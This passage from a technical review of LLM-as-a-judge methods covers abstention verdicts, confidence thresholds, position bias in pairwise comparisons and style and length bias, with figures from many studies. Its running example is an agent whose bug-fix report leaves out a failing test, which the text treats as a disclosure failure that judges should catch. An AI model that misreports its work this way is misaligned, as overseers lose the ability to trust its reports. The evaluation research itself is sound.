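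On the other seven sets, which mostly use graded scales, each LLM judge abstained on 12 to 29 of 3,778 pairs. Most of these abstentions were on one dialogue criterion, "The system is able to recover from errors that it makes." GPT-5.6 Luna abstained on 11 of the 25 dialogues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 14 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20. Human raters also answered "N/A" in 29 of 125 ratings on this criterion, usually with a note that the system had made no error.

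These abstentions were therefore mostly about whether the criterion applied. The graded scales combined "Cannot assess / not applicable" into one option, although a combination rule has to treat the two situations differently. The yes-or-no option mentioned only insufficient evidence and came with an instruction to use it rarely. That may explain why it was never chosen, but the sets also differed in other ways. Writing the condition into the criterion ("if the system makes an error, it recovers") would reserve the "undecided" verdict for dialogues where it is unclear whether there was an error.

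When judges do abstain, they often choose the wrong cases. *Autorubric* includes a test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, nine of which have the reference label "N/A" for how specific the answer is. Gemini 3 Flash chose "N/A" for 16 conversations, including only six of those nine. The label again means that the criterion does not apply, and a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so the test provides little evidence of how judges handle missing evidence.

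### Over-commitment and over-abstention

*CliniCARE-Bench* is a better test of whether models recognise cases they cannot settle. It contains 750 cases, 30 for each of 25 audit questions, based on real hospital records. The agents retrieve the evidence themselves, which makes the task harder than judging a log in a prompt, but they too have to apply written criteria to long records. Chatrath and colleagues define two errors:

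*over-commitment = indeterminate cases that get a yes or no ÷ all indeterminate cases*

*over-abstention = settled cases that get an indeterminate verdict ÷ all settled cases*

Across 16 systems, over-commitment rates ranged from 21.3% to 55.3%, and over-abstention rates from 7.3% to 16.5%. Because every system's over-commitment rate was higher than its over-abstention rate, Chatrath and colleagues conclude that they all abstain too little.

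The number of errors gives a different picture. All the published percentages fit a split of 150 indeterminate and 600 settled cases, which gives these counts for five of the systems:

| System | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Indeterminate cases decided | Settled cases left indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 11.2% | 32 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0% | 10.5% | 48 | 63 |
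| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 7.7% | 58 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 16.5% | 59 | 99 |
| MiniMax M3 | 55.3% | 10.5% | 83 | 63 |

Seven of the 16 systems, including three in this table, wrongly abstained on more cases than they wrongly decided. They abstained about as often as they should have, or more often, but on the wrong cases. Simply telling such a system to abstain more would probably reduce over-commitment but also increase needless abstentions.

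One case closely resembles the truncated log. A patient with cirrhosis was admitted with confusion caused by liver disease, and the question was what had triggered it. An abdominal infection was a major candidate, but the record contained no test of the abdominal fluid, so the reference verdict was "Lack of Data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, and seven of those 13 answers stated that the infection had been ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer mentioned the missing test but was still no. A judge can therefore mention a gap and still give a definite verdict, which is a reason to let code assign "undecided" whenever the required evidence is absent from an incomplete log.

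### Labels for cases with more than one right answer

Testing the third verdict requires labels that allow for it. In many datasets, annotators must choose one rating, and RuVerBench excludes criteria that depend on missing information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, 2025) examines items for which several ratings are correct. It separates three choices in validating a judge: how people give their ratings, how the team combines them, and which measure of agreement it uses. Indeterminate items can affect which judge a team selects and what it concludes about the models being judged.

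Suppose 80 of 100 deletions are clear cases and the other 20 involve temporary files. Three of five annotators fail the temporary-file deletions and two pass them, so the majority label is "fail".

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases right | 76 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Verdict on the temporary files | Pass | Fail |
| Accuracy with majority labels | 76% | 90% |
| Accuracy if either verdict counts as right | 96% | 90% |

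With majority labels, the team would choose judge Y, although judge X makes fewer errors on the cases with a clear answer. Letting annotators mark every verdict they consider defensible would avoid this. For a tri-state judge, the team can also label items with two defensible verdicts "undecided" and measure how often the judge over-commits on them.

### Deciding only above a confidence threshold

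Code can also mark a case undecided when the judge's confidence falls below a threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set that threshold so that the remaining verdicts match human judgments at a chosen rate. The paper studies choices between two answers, but the method also works for pass-or-fail verdicts.

1. Collect human labels for a calibration set, and record the judge's verdict and confidence for each item.
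2. Start with a very high threshold, so that the judge decides only its most confident items.
3. Count its disagreements with people on those items, and calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the target.

The upper limit on the disagreement rate allows for chance in the calibration set. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, and the team accepts a 10% risk of missing it. If the judge disagrees with people on 10 of 200 items above a threshold, the upper limit is about 7.6% and the threshold is acceptable. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate is 7.5%, but the upper limit is about 10.5%, so the threshold is too low.

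The method decides more items if the judge's confidence predicts its errors well. GPT-4-turbo's confidence in its choices between summaries differed from its agreement with people by 0.196 on average. Jung and colleagues reduced this gap to 0.039 with "simulated annotators". They prompted the model five times, each time with five examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaged the probabilities, so confidence falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

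They then combined three judges, from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each item went to the next judge only if the previous one was not confident enough, and remained undecided if no judge was confident enough. The table shows results for a target of 90% agreement on the summaries, over 1,000 random splits of the data with 500 calibration items each.

| Method | Items decided | Splits that reached 90% agreement |
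|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo decides if its stated probability is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by observed disagreement alone | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, threshold set by the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two methods decide almost the same share of items, but only the one with the upper limit reliably reaches the target. However, it leaves 44.3% of the items undecided.

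The guarantee covers average agreement on the decided items, so it doesn't apply to any particular verdict or criterion. It also assumes that new outputs resemble the calibration set, and a new agent version may produce outputs that don't. The judges are old models, but the method doesn't depend on them.

Sending undecided items to another LLM judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a classifier that passed its least confident items to an LLM judge. Even with thresholds chosen on the test items, combinations using the inexpensive LLM judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. They often reduced costs, but the LLM judges made too many of the same mistakes to improve accuracy much. Jung and colleagues raised agreement by leaving hard items undecided, whereas these combinations had to decide nearly everything. For the billing agent, recovering the log or asking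 the developer is likely to resolve more cases than asking another model.

### Reporting coverage with accuracy

A third verdict can make a judge look better just because it decides less. A judge that always answers undecided never flips and never makes a false pass. The results should therefore include both of these figures:

*coverage = items with a pass or fail ÷ all items*

*accuracy on decided items = correct passes and fails ÷ items with a pass or fail*

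Suppose a judge gets 79 of 100 reports right when it has to decide them all. Two new versions each leave 30 undecided.

| | Must decide | Undecided on hard cases | Undecided at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct verdicts | 79 | 64 | 55 |
| Wrong verdicts | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| Accuracy on decided items | 79% | 91% | 79% |

Both new versions give fewer wrong verdicts, but only the one that abstains on hard cases is more accurate on the cases it decides. It sends 30 cases to human review, which avoids 15 wrong verdicts but gives up 15 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does and how much work the reviews take.

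In *CliniCARE-Bench*, three models judged each patient record, and the majority verdict became the reference. Clinicians reviewed a sample and agreed with the majority on 64 of 70 cases, or 91%. They agreed on all 46 unanimous cases, but on only 18 of the 24 with a two-to-one split. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would have raised agreement from 91% to 100% while lowering coverage to 66%. The true error rate on unanimous cases could still be about 6%, given the small sample. The clinicians also worked from the three models' reports instead of the full records, so they could easily have missed evidence that all three models had overlooked.

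### A new boundary for flips

Adding an undecided verdict replaces the boundary between pass and fail with two, one between pass and undecided and one between undecided and fail. Verdicts can flip at both. The table compares an ordinary majority of five runs with a rule that at least four of the five must agree, assuming the judge's runs are independent.

| Chance of a pass in one run | Majority of 5: flips | Four of 5 must agree: undecided | Any change of verdict | Changes between pass and fail |
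|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 63% | 54% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 26% | 39% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 8% | 15% | 0.1% |

The last two columns show how often the outcome differs if the team repeats the whole procedure. Requiring four votes makes changes between pass and fail rare, but the verdict changes more often overall because many items move in and out of undecided. A team that sends undecided items to a person may accept this, since a change then leads to a review instead of reversing a release decision. But a single flip rate would hide the drop in changes between pass and fail, so the team should count those separately from changes that involve undecided.

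None of the studies in this section measured how a third verdict affects flips between pass and fail. To find out, a team could run the same judge several times on the same labeled items, with and without the undecided option. The option will prevent some flips simply because an item that stays undecided cannot flip between pass and fail. For a fairer comparison, the team could set aside as many items from the two-verdict judge's results as the other judge left undecided, starting with those on which the two-verdict judge's runs split most evenly. If the judge with the undecided option has no fewer flips and no higher accuracy on the items it decides, the option is no better than counting votes across runs.

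## Position bias: judging both orders

A judge that compares two outputs may prefer one because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose agents R and S both fix a rounding bug in a billing program, and a judge has to choose the better report. The judge picks whichever report comes first. Rerunning the comparison in only one order would not reveal this bias.

### Two calls, or one random order

The standard remedy takes two calls:

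1. Show the judge R's report and then S's, and record which agent wins.
2. In a fresh call, show S's report and then R's, with everything else unchanged.
3. If the same agent wins both times, accept it as the winner.
4. Otherwise, record a tie or send the pair to a person.

Labels such as "Response A" should stay with the slots when the reports are swapped, so that the swap also cancels any preference for a label. A tie from step 4 shows only that the judge gave no stable answer, not that the reports are equally good, so "undecided" is the more accurate record for a release decision.

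Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judge calls as judging both orders. It removes position bias from an average but not from a single verdict. Suppose two agents' reports are equally good on 100 tasks, and the judge picks the first report 90% of the time. If agent R's report always comes first, R wins about 90 comparisons. If a coin toss sets the order, R comes first in about 50 comparisons and wins about 45 of them, plus about 5 of the other 50, which gives the correct total of about 50. The judge still picks the first report in about 90 of the 100 comparisons, but these verdicts cancel in the total because about half of them favour each agent.

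### The 2023 findings

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested judges on pairs of very similar answers, made by asking GPT-3.5 each question twice. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. The researchers chose to declare an answer the winner only if it won in both orders. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers left them out by default, partly because high consistency may not mean high accuracy.

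In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 80 questions. Vicuna won 2.5% of comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, although the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs, it changed its verdict on 46.3% of them after the order was swapped, but on only 5.0% of pairs when Vicuna faced a weaker model. A swap test therefore needs pairs about as close in quality as the ones the judge will grade.

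### Two layouts for judging summaries

The most detailed recent test is in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Four open-weight models each summarised 200 recent science articles from The Guardian to about a tenth of their original length, so that length would not decide the comparisons. Four LLM judges then compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, which gave 1,200 swap pairs per judge.

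The researchers repeated this with two prompt layouts. One put the article before the summaries, next to the first, and the other put it after them, next to the second. Judges had to pick a winner. The table shows how often they picked the same slot in both orders, and so chose a different summary each time.

| Judge | Layout | Winner reversed | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
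| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 53% | 52% | 1% |
| | Summaries first | 33% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 28% | 11% | 17% |
| | Summaries first | 46% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| | Summaries first | 49% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| | Summaries first | 24% | 11% | 12% |

In seven of the eight rows, judges favoured the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary in one layout and the second in the other. A team that changes its prompt layout should therefore repeat the swap test, even if it keeps the same judge.

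Some of these reversals are noise. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts in the summaries-first layout, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts and GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9%. Order therefore explains nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's 46% reversal rate, but noise could explain more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's 24%. The even split between slots in GPT-OSS-120b's last row is consistent with noise.

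Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they cannot see a difference in quality. Their evidence is limited, because the summaries were barely more similar in pairs where the verdict changed with the order than in pairs where it stayed the same (0.876 against 0.868 on a measure of textual similarity). They point out, however, that nearly all the pairs were very similar. Wang and colleagues' results offer some support, since GPT-4's verdicts conflicted between orders more often when its scores for the two answers were close.

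### Counting the outcomes of a swap

Once a judge may also answer "Equal", a swap pair has four possible outcomes. These are the counts for GPT-5-mini with the article first, reconstructed from the published percentages:

| Outcome | Swap pairs |
|---|---|
| The same summary wins in both orders | 579 |
| The same slot wins in both orders | 153 |
| Equal in one order, a winner in the other | 317 |
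| Equal in both orders | 151 |
| Total | 1,200 |

Four measures follow from them:

- *strict reversal = same slot twice ÷ all pairs* = 153 ÷ 1,200, or 12.8%
- *order disagreement = (same slot twice + Equal once) ÷ all pairs* = 470 ÷ 1,200, or 39.2%
- *stable tie = Equal twice ÷ all pairs* = 151 ÷ 1,200, or 12.6%
- *winner coverage = same summary twice ÷ all pairs* = 579 ÷ 1,200, or about 48%

Reporting only strict reversals would make this judge look much more consistent than it is. The report should also give order disagreement, together with winner coverage, because calling more ties can lower a judge's disagreement rate.

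### An Equal option and written reflection

An "Equal" option gives judges an alternative to guessing, but when they gave one overall preference, it raised order disagreement in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's disagreement rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. Its strict reversals fell by more than half, but many pairs now got "Equal" in only one order.

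Adding an "Equal" option made DeepSeek-V3.1 pick the first slot more often, even though it almost never chose "Equal". When the article came first, the model's order disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

Zarei and colleagues then had judges compare the summaries separately on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In half of the conditions, the judge first wrote a reflection on each summary alone, with a short paragraph on each criterion, without picking a winner. It then saw the same two reflections in both orders. The table shows order disagreement over all four criteria, and winner coverage with both measures in place.

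| Judge | Layout | Neither | Equal only | Reflection only | Both | Winner coverage with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 73.8% | 44.7% | 61.6% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| | Summaries first | 82.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 40.3% | 32.1% | 26.7% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| | Summaries first | 49.9% | 52.8% | 34.5% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 32.8% | 19.1% | 40.9% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
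| | Summaries first | 34.1% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 40.3% | 35.6% | 45.1% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| | Summaries first | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.9% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

Together, the two measures cut order disagreement by 44% to 65% in every row, while either one alone sometimes raised it. But with both in use, judges picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of pairs, because they answered "Equal" both times on 51% to 67%.

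The choice of baseline also makes the improvement look larger. Without either measure, judging by criterion produced more disagreement than a simple overall preference in seven of the eight rows. Compared with a forced overall preference, the full method lowered disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven rows and raised it from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. This comparison is rough because it sets four narrow questions against one broad one.

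Much of the low coverage comes from criteria on which the summaries hardly differed. On fluency, judges gave stable ties on 59% to 98% of pairs. On informativeness, where the summaries did differ, winner coverage ranged from 12% for GPT-4o-mini to 69% for DeepSeek-V3.1, both with the summaries first. Median order disagreement was also highest on informativeness, at 42.7%, compared with 4.0% on fluency.

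When a judge picks a winner in both orders, a change of winner shows that its choice still depends on position. With both measures, the winner changed in 7% to 21% of these pairs for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b, but in 42% to 51% for GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o-mini's remaining choices still depended heavily on position.

The experiment used no human labels, so we can't tell whether the extra ties are correct or the judges stopped reporting differences that people would notice. Each per-criterion condition ran only once, so small differences in the table may be noise.

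### How much judges differ

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimate each judge's position bias along with the quality of the outputs. In their model, a pair has a preference θ, which is positive if R is better, and the judge has a bias β, which is positive if it favours the first slot. The log-odds of choosing R over S are:

*R first: 2θ + 2β*

*R second: 2θ − 2β*

Adding the two lines cancels the bias, and subtracting them cancels the preference. With only one order, we can't separate the two, because the judge may have chosen R for its quality or its position. Forced choices also make ties hard to identify. A judge that picks R half the time may consider every pair equal, or may have real preferences that happen to split evenly.

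On pairs of summaries from SummEval, three judges all favoured the summary in the second slot, but by very different amounts. The odds in the table are calculated from β and assume the two summaries are equally good.

| Judge | β | Odds of choosing the second slot | Second slot won twice | First slot won twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 1.2 to 1 | 68 pairs | 38 pairs |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 3.1 to 1 | 273 pairs | 27 pairs |
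| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 110 to 1 | 794 pairs | 1 pair |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is consistent with no bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most biased of the three. In Ayyagari's study, which used different material, it almost never changed its verdict on reruns. Prompt layout can reverse which slot a judge favours, so β applies to a model with a particular prompt and not to the model in general.

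A model's size and use of reasoning only roughly predict its position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more severe bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and almost none when models reason at length before answering. But in *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, that chose the first response in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs.

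Pairs of identical responses are a weak test of position bias. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 called ties on identical answers but strongly favoured one position when the answers were only similar. Soumik used identical pairs to conclude that position bias had become negligible, because five judges showed a bias of at most 0.04. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on responses that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average when the order was swapped, and the best judge did so in 24.4%.

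### Estimating the order effect and removing it

For rankings, a statistical model can remove the order effect. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this equation for the probability *p* that a judge prefers candidate *i* to candidate *j*:

*logit(p) = sᵢ − sⱼ + a × b*

The logit is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The judge's scores for the two candidates are *sᵢ* and *sⱼ*, and *b* is the judge's order effect, which is positive if the judge favours the first slot. The value of *a* is 1 when candidate *i* comes first and −1 when it comes second.

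Suppose *i* scores 0.5 higher than *j*, and *b* is 1.5. The judge prefers *i* 88% of the time when *i* comes first (a logit of 2) and 27% of the time when it comes second (a logit of −1). Without the order effect, the logit would be 0.5 and the judge would prefer *i* 62% of the time.

Estimating the order effect *b* doesn't require judging every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, seeing the first-named candidate first each time. Adding the three logits cancels all the scores and leaves 3*b*. A design with no such loop and no pair in both orders cannot separate the order effect from quality.

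Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders. They then tested five order-sensitive judges on data in which only 5% of comparisons had the order swapped. A ranking model that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL remained stable. DIAL scores the models being ranked, so it corrects the leaderboard for order but doesn't show which of two particular reports is better. Correcting for order also doesn't make a judge agree with people, so a separate part of DIAL uses a limited set of human comparisons to do that.

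Averaging the two orders is simpler but understates differences in quality. In the example, the average of 88% and 27% is 57%, not 62%. Liu and colleagues show that when candidates are close in quality, averaging multiplies a judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by about:

*1 − D²*

Here *D* is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. For a judge that picks the first 90% of the time, *D* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its apparent sensitivity falls to 36% of the true value. This matters when a ranking gives less weight to judges that seem insensitive. On MT-Bench, adjusting for position moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1 into first place, matching the human votes.

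### The order of score options

Judging each report alone avoids bias from the order of the reports, but the prompt still lists the possible scores in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether judges favour a score because of its place in that list. Their method, balanced permutation, uses ten orders for a five-point scale. Five are rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 (such as 2-3-4-5-1), and the other five are rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Every score appears exactly twice in each place, so a judge without position bias would choose each place 20% of the time.

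On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B favored the last position, choosing it 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

Averaging the scores from all ten orders in the balanced set cancels the bias, but it improved agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges. In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the average's correlation with human ratings was 0.02 to 0.08 higher than with ten runs in one fixed order. Ten random orders did about as well as the balanced set. Three orders gave about 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, so a few random orders are usually enough.

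Position bias can also affect pass-or-fail criteria. For five of the six judges, the bias was strongest with either two or nine options. The two-option scales used descriptions from longer scales, so concrete atomic criteria may be less affected. A team can check its own criteria by listing "fail" before "pass" on part of its labeled sample.

The order of criteria in a shared call also significantly affected scores in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids this problem.

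### What the second call buys

DIAL's equation also shows what the rule of winning twice can achieve. Let *s* be the difference in the judge's scores for two outputs. If the calls are independent, the odds that a consistent winner is the output with the higher score are:

*e^(s + b) × e^(s − b) = e^(2s)*

The order effect *b* drops out. The table shows the result for a score difference of 0.5.

| Judge picks the first of two equal outputs | Better output wins in one call, random order | Winner coverage with both orders | Consistent winners that are the better output |
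|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 53% | 73% |
| 82% | 57% | 32% | 73% |
| 90% | 55% | 20% | 73% |

Position bias reduces the number of consistent winners but not their accuracy. Their 73% accuracy is what two agreeing votes from an unbiased judge would give. The "better" response here is the one with the higher score from the judge itself, so judging both orders won't correct scores that reward the wrong thing.

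Experiments with human labels also suggest small gains in accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared six calls in one order with three calls in each order. Using both orders raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT, or one to three questions out of 80. In Soumik's comparison, no judge gained significantly from the swap alone after correction for multiple tests. *JudgeLM* (2023) makes a similar objection to calling reversals ties, and instead trains the judge on examples in both orders.

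Reversals are more useful for deciding which pairs a person should judge. Wang and colleagues sent people the 16 questions (20%) on which GPT-4's six verdicts varied most, and accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Part of that gain is automatic, because the human majority was also the reference answer. Sending 16 random questions would have corrected about six errors and raised accuracy to about 70%, whereas the 16 unstable questions contained about nine errors.

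For the two billing reports, the team should judge both orders and have a person read the pair if the winner changes. For a ranking over many tasks, a random order may be enough if the bias is mild. If the judge is strongly biased, a random order adds a lot of random noise to every verdict, so judging both orders gives a steadier average.

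## Style and length: separating presentation from substance

Judging each pair of reports in both orders cancels a preference for the first or second position, but not a preference for long or well-formatted reports, because a report keeps its length and formatting in either position. A judge with such a preference picks the same report both times, so its verdicts look consistent.

Soumik measured formatting bias with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in markdown (headings, bold text, bullet points) and one in plain prose, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version 76 percentage points more often than the plain one. The difference was 72 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 for Llama 3.3 70B, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 10. In a tiny human comparison, two people judged 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown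 57% of the time. Every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

Formatting seems to matter much less when one answer is plainly wrong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave wrong solutions to maths problems a textbook layout and left the correct ones as plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution in 97.6% of 500 pairs, and Gemma 4 26B, the weakest of three judges, did so in 91.2%. Fabricated citations misled the judges more often. When wrong answers to factual questions cited invented studies, accuracy was 78.8% for Claude and 51.0% for Gemma.

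### Rewriting the billing report

The probe changes how an output is presented, keeps its content fixed and checks whether the verdict changes. Keeping the content fixed is hard because changing the presentation can also change what the output claims.

| Rewrite of the billing report | Change | Trap to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted | Put the bug, the tests and the files under headings | A tick beside "Tests" claims that they passed |
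| Longer | Repeat each sentence at the end | Ordinary filler often adds new claims |
| More confident | "I fixed the bug" becomes "I have definitely fixed the bug" | "Fully verified" is a new claim |

All three versions still omit the failing test, so all three should fail on disclosure. The team should run the same rewrites on reports that deserve a pass, and count changes from fail to pass separately from changes from pass to fail. Reruns alone cause some changes in both directions, but a style preference shows up as an excess in one.

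*BabelJudge* (2026) pads answers by repeating sentences. Repetition adds no claims but makes the answer slightly worse, so a judge comparing the two versions should pick the original rather than call a tie. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses layout changes, paraphrases, and longer and shorter versions. It also includes rewrites that deliberately violate the rubric, which should change the verdict.

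Tests of style bias also need rewrites that change the substance, because a judge can resist style by ignoring everything. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 600 research ideas in wordier, grander or more confident language, and also made versions that lacked substance or contained a logical flaw. Their style-sensitivity index simplifies to the average absolute gap between the scores of a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase, so ordinary rerun noise raises it. General-purpose judges averaged 0.566. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, scored 0.078 when it was also given a fixed set of background papers, but it never gave the idea with more substance the higher score.

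To avoid rewarding such a judge, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a judge as robust only if its verdict is correct on both the original and the rewritten pair. The paper also explains that the probe is unsuitable for datasets in which people chose between answers from two different models, because their choices already reflect the original styles and a rewrite can make the label wrong. The probe works best with labels that depend on a fact, such as whether the report mentions the failing test.

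### Equalising length before judging

In the summary-judging study described in the previous section, Zarei and colleagues first had the judges compare summaries whose length varied freely. They then enforced the target of a tenth of the article's length with a loop:

1. A program counts the words in the draft.
2. If the count is more than 10% off the target, the model receives the count, the target and the difference, and revises the draft.
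3. The loop repeats until the draft fits, or keeps the closest version after 100 attempts.

When the models were only asked for a length, 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts and 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's were close enough. With the loop, all but 4 of the 800 summaries met the target.

| | First drafts | After length control |
|---|---|---|
| Decided pairs won by the longer summary | 74% | 57% |
| Correlation between length difference and verdict | 0.25 | 0.16 |
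| Average length gap between winner and loser | 13–14 words | About 1 word |

Length control removed most of the longer summary's advantage, but that doesn't prove the judges had been rewarding length itself. The revisions also changed content, and a longer draft may have won because it contained one more fact. One extra word can hardly sway a judge, so the remaining 57% probably reflects something correlated with length, such as which model wrote the summary. Without human labels, the study can't show whether accuracy improved. The loop checks only the word count, so it would not detect a revision that dropped or distorted a fact.

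A fixed length suits summaries better than agents' reports. Three failing tests take more words to report than none, and an agent with a word limit may leave out the failures. Another option is to compare only outputs of similar length. Ayyagari did this as a check, keeping only the prompts on which a model's output was within 25% of the baseline's length. This leaves the outputs unchanged but discards data, and the remaining prompts may not be typical.

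### Stripping the formatting

A program can remove headings, bold text, emoji and bullet marks before the outputs go to the judge, so the judge can't reward them. The program should keep any code, tables and line breaks that carry meaning.

Soumik recommends this for comparing models, but none of the study's nine strategies included it, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. It also does not change length or tone.

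A team could even out tone by having a model rewrite every output in the same neutral style, but this is riskier because the rewrite may change the content. When Ji and colleagues had people check 40 plain rewrites, 95% had kept the substance of the original. That may be good enough for comparing systems on average, but one altered report in twenty is a lot for a release decision. Hedges are especially vulnerable because a rewrite may turn "I believe the bug is fixed" into "the bug is fixed", which is a stronger claim.

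### Judging content and style separately

Another option is to score style under its own criteria, to keep it from affecting the other scores. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion, to keep polished writing from raising unrelated scores. Listing the criteria in one prompt would cost less.

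In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested how well the cheaper version works. For each of Arena-Hard's 500 questions, four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same reply. The judges were instructed in the prompt not to favour longer responses or mix criteria.

The researchers then calculated what they call schematic adherence, which measures how well the criterion scores predict the overall score:

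*overall score = constant + sum of (weight × criterion score) + error*

A regression finds the weights on the criterion scores that best fit the overall scores, and R² is the share of the variation in overall scores that it explains. A second regression adds squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values. The table shows the share of variation that remains unexplained.

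| Judge | Without written reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges depart from their own rubrics, but part of the gap has other causes. The prompt asked the judges to decide for each task how much each criterion should count, so even a judge that followed its rubric would deviate from a regression with fixed weights. In the runs without reasoning, about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores were unreadable and defaulted to "no preference".

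The scores on the five criteria also reflected something close to a single factor, so together they contained little more information than one score. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, meaning a judge that rated an answer highly on one criterion nearly always did so on the others.

Scores for different criteria can legitimately be highly correlated, because a good answer is often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that trained people's scores for different traits of an essay also correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, mostly because some essays are better overall. Not every judge merges its criteria. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges separated four qualities of summaries about as sharply as experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers, although they grouped the qualities differently.

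Feuer and colleagues didn't vary style while holding content fixed, so their results can't show that it was style that leaked into the other scores. Correctness may have dominated all of them. The results do show that naming criteria and forbidding the judge to mix them doesn't guarantee separate judgments. Judging correctness, conciseness or style alone changed the scores a great deal but left the ranking of the models mostly the same, so separate prompts may not be enough either.

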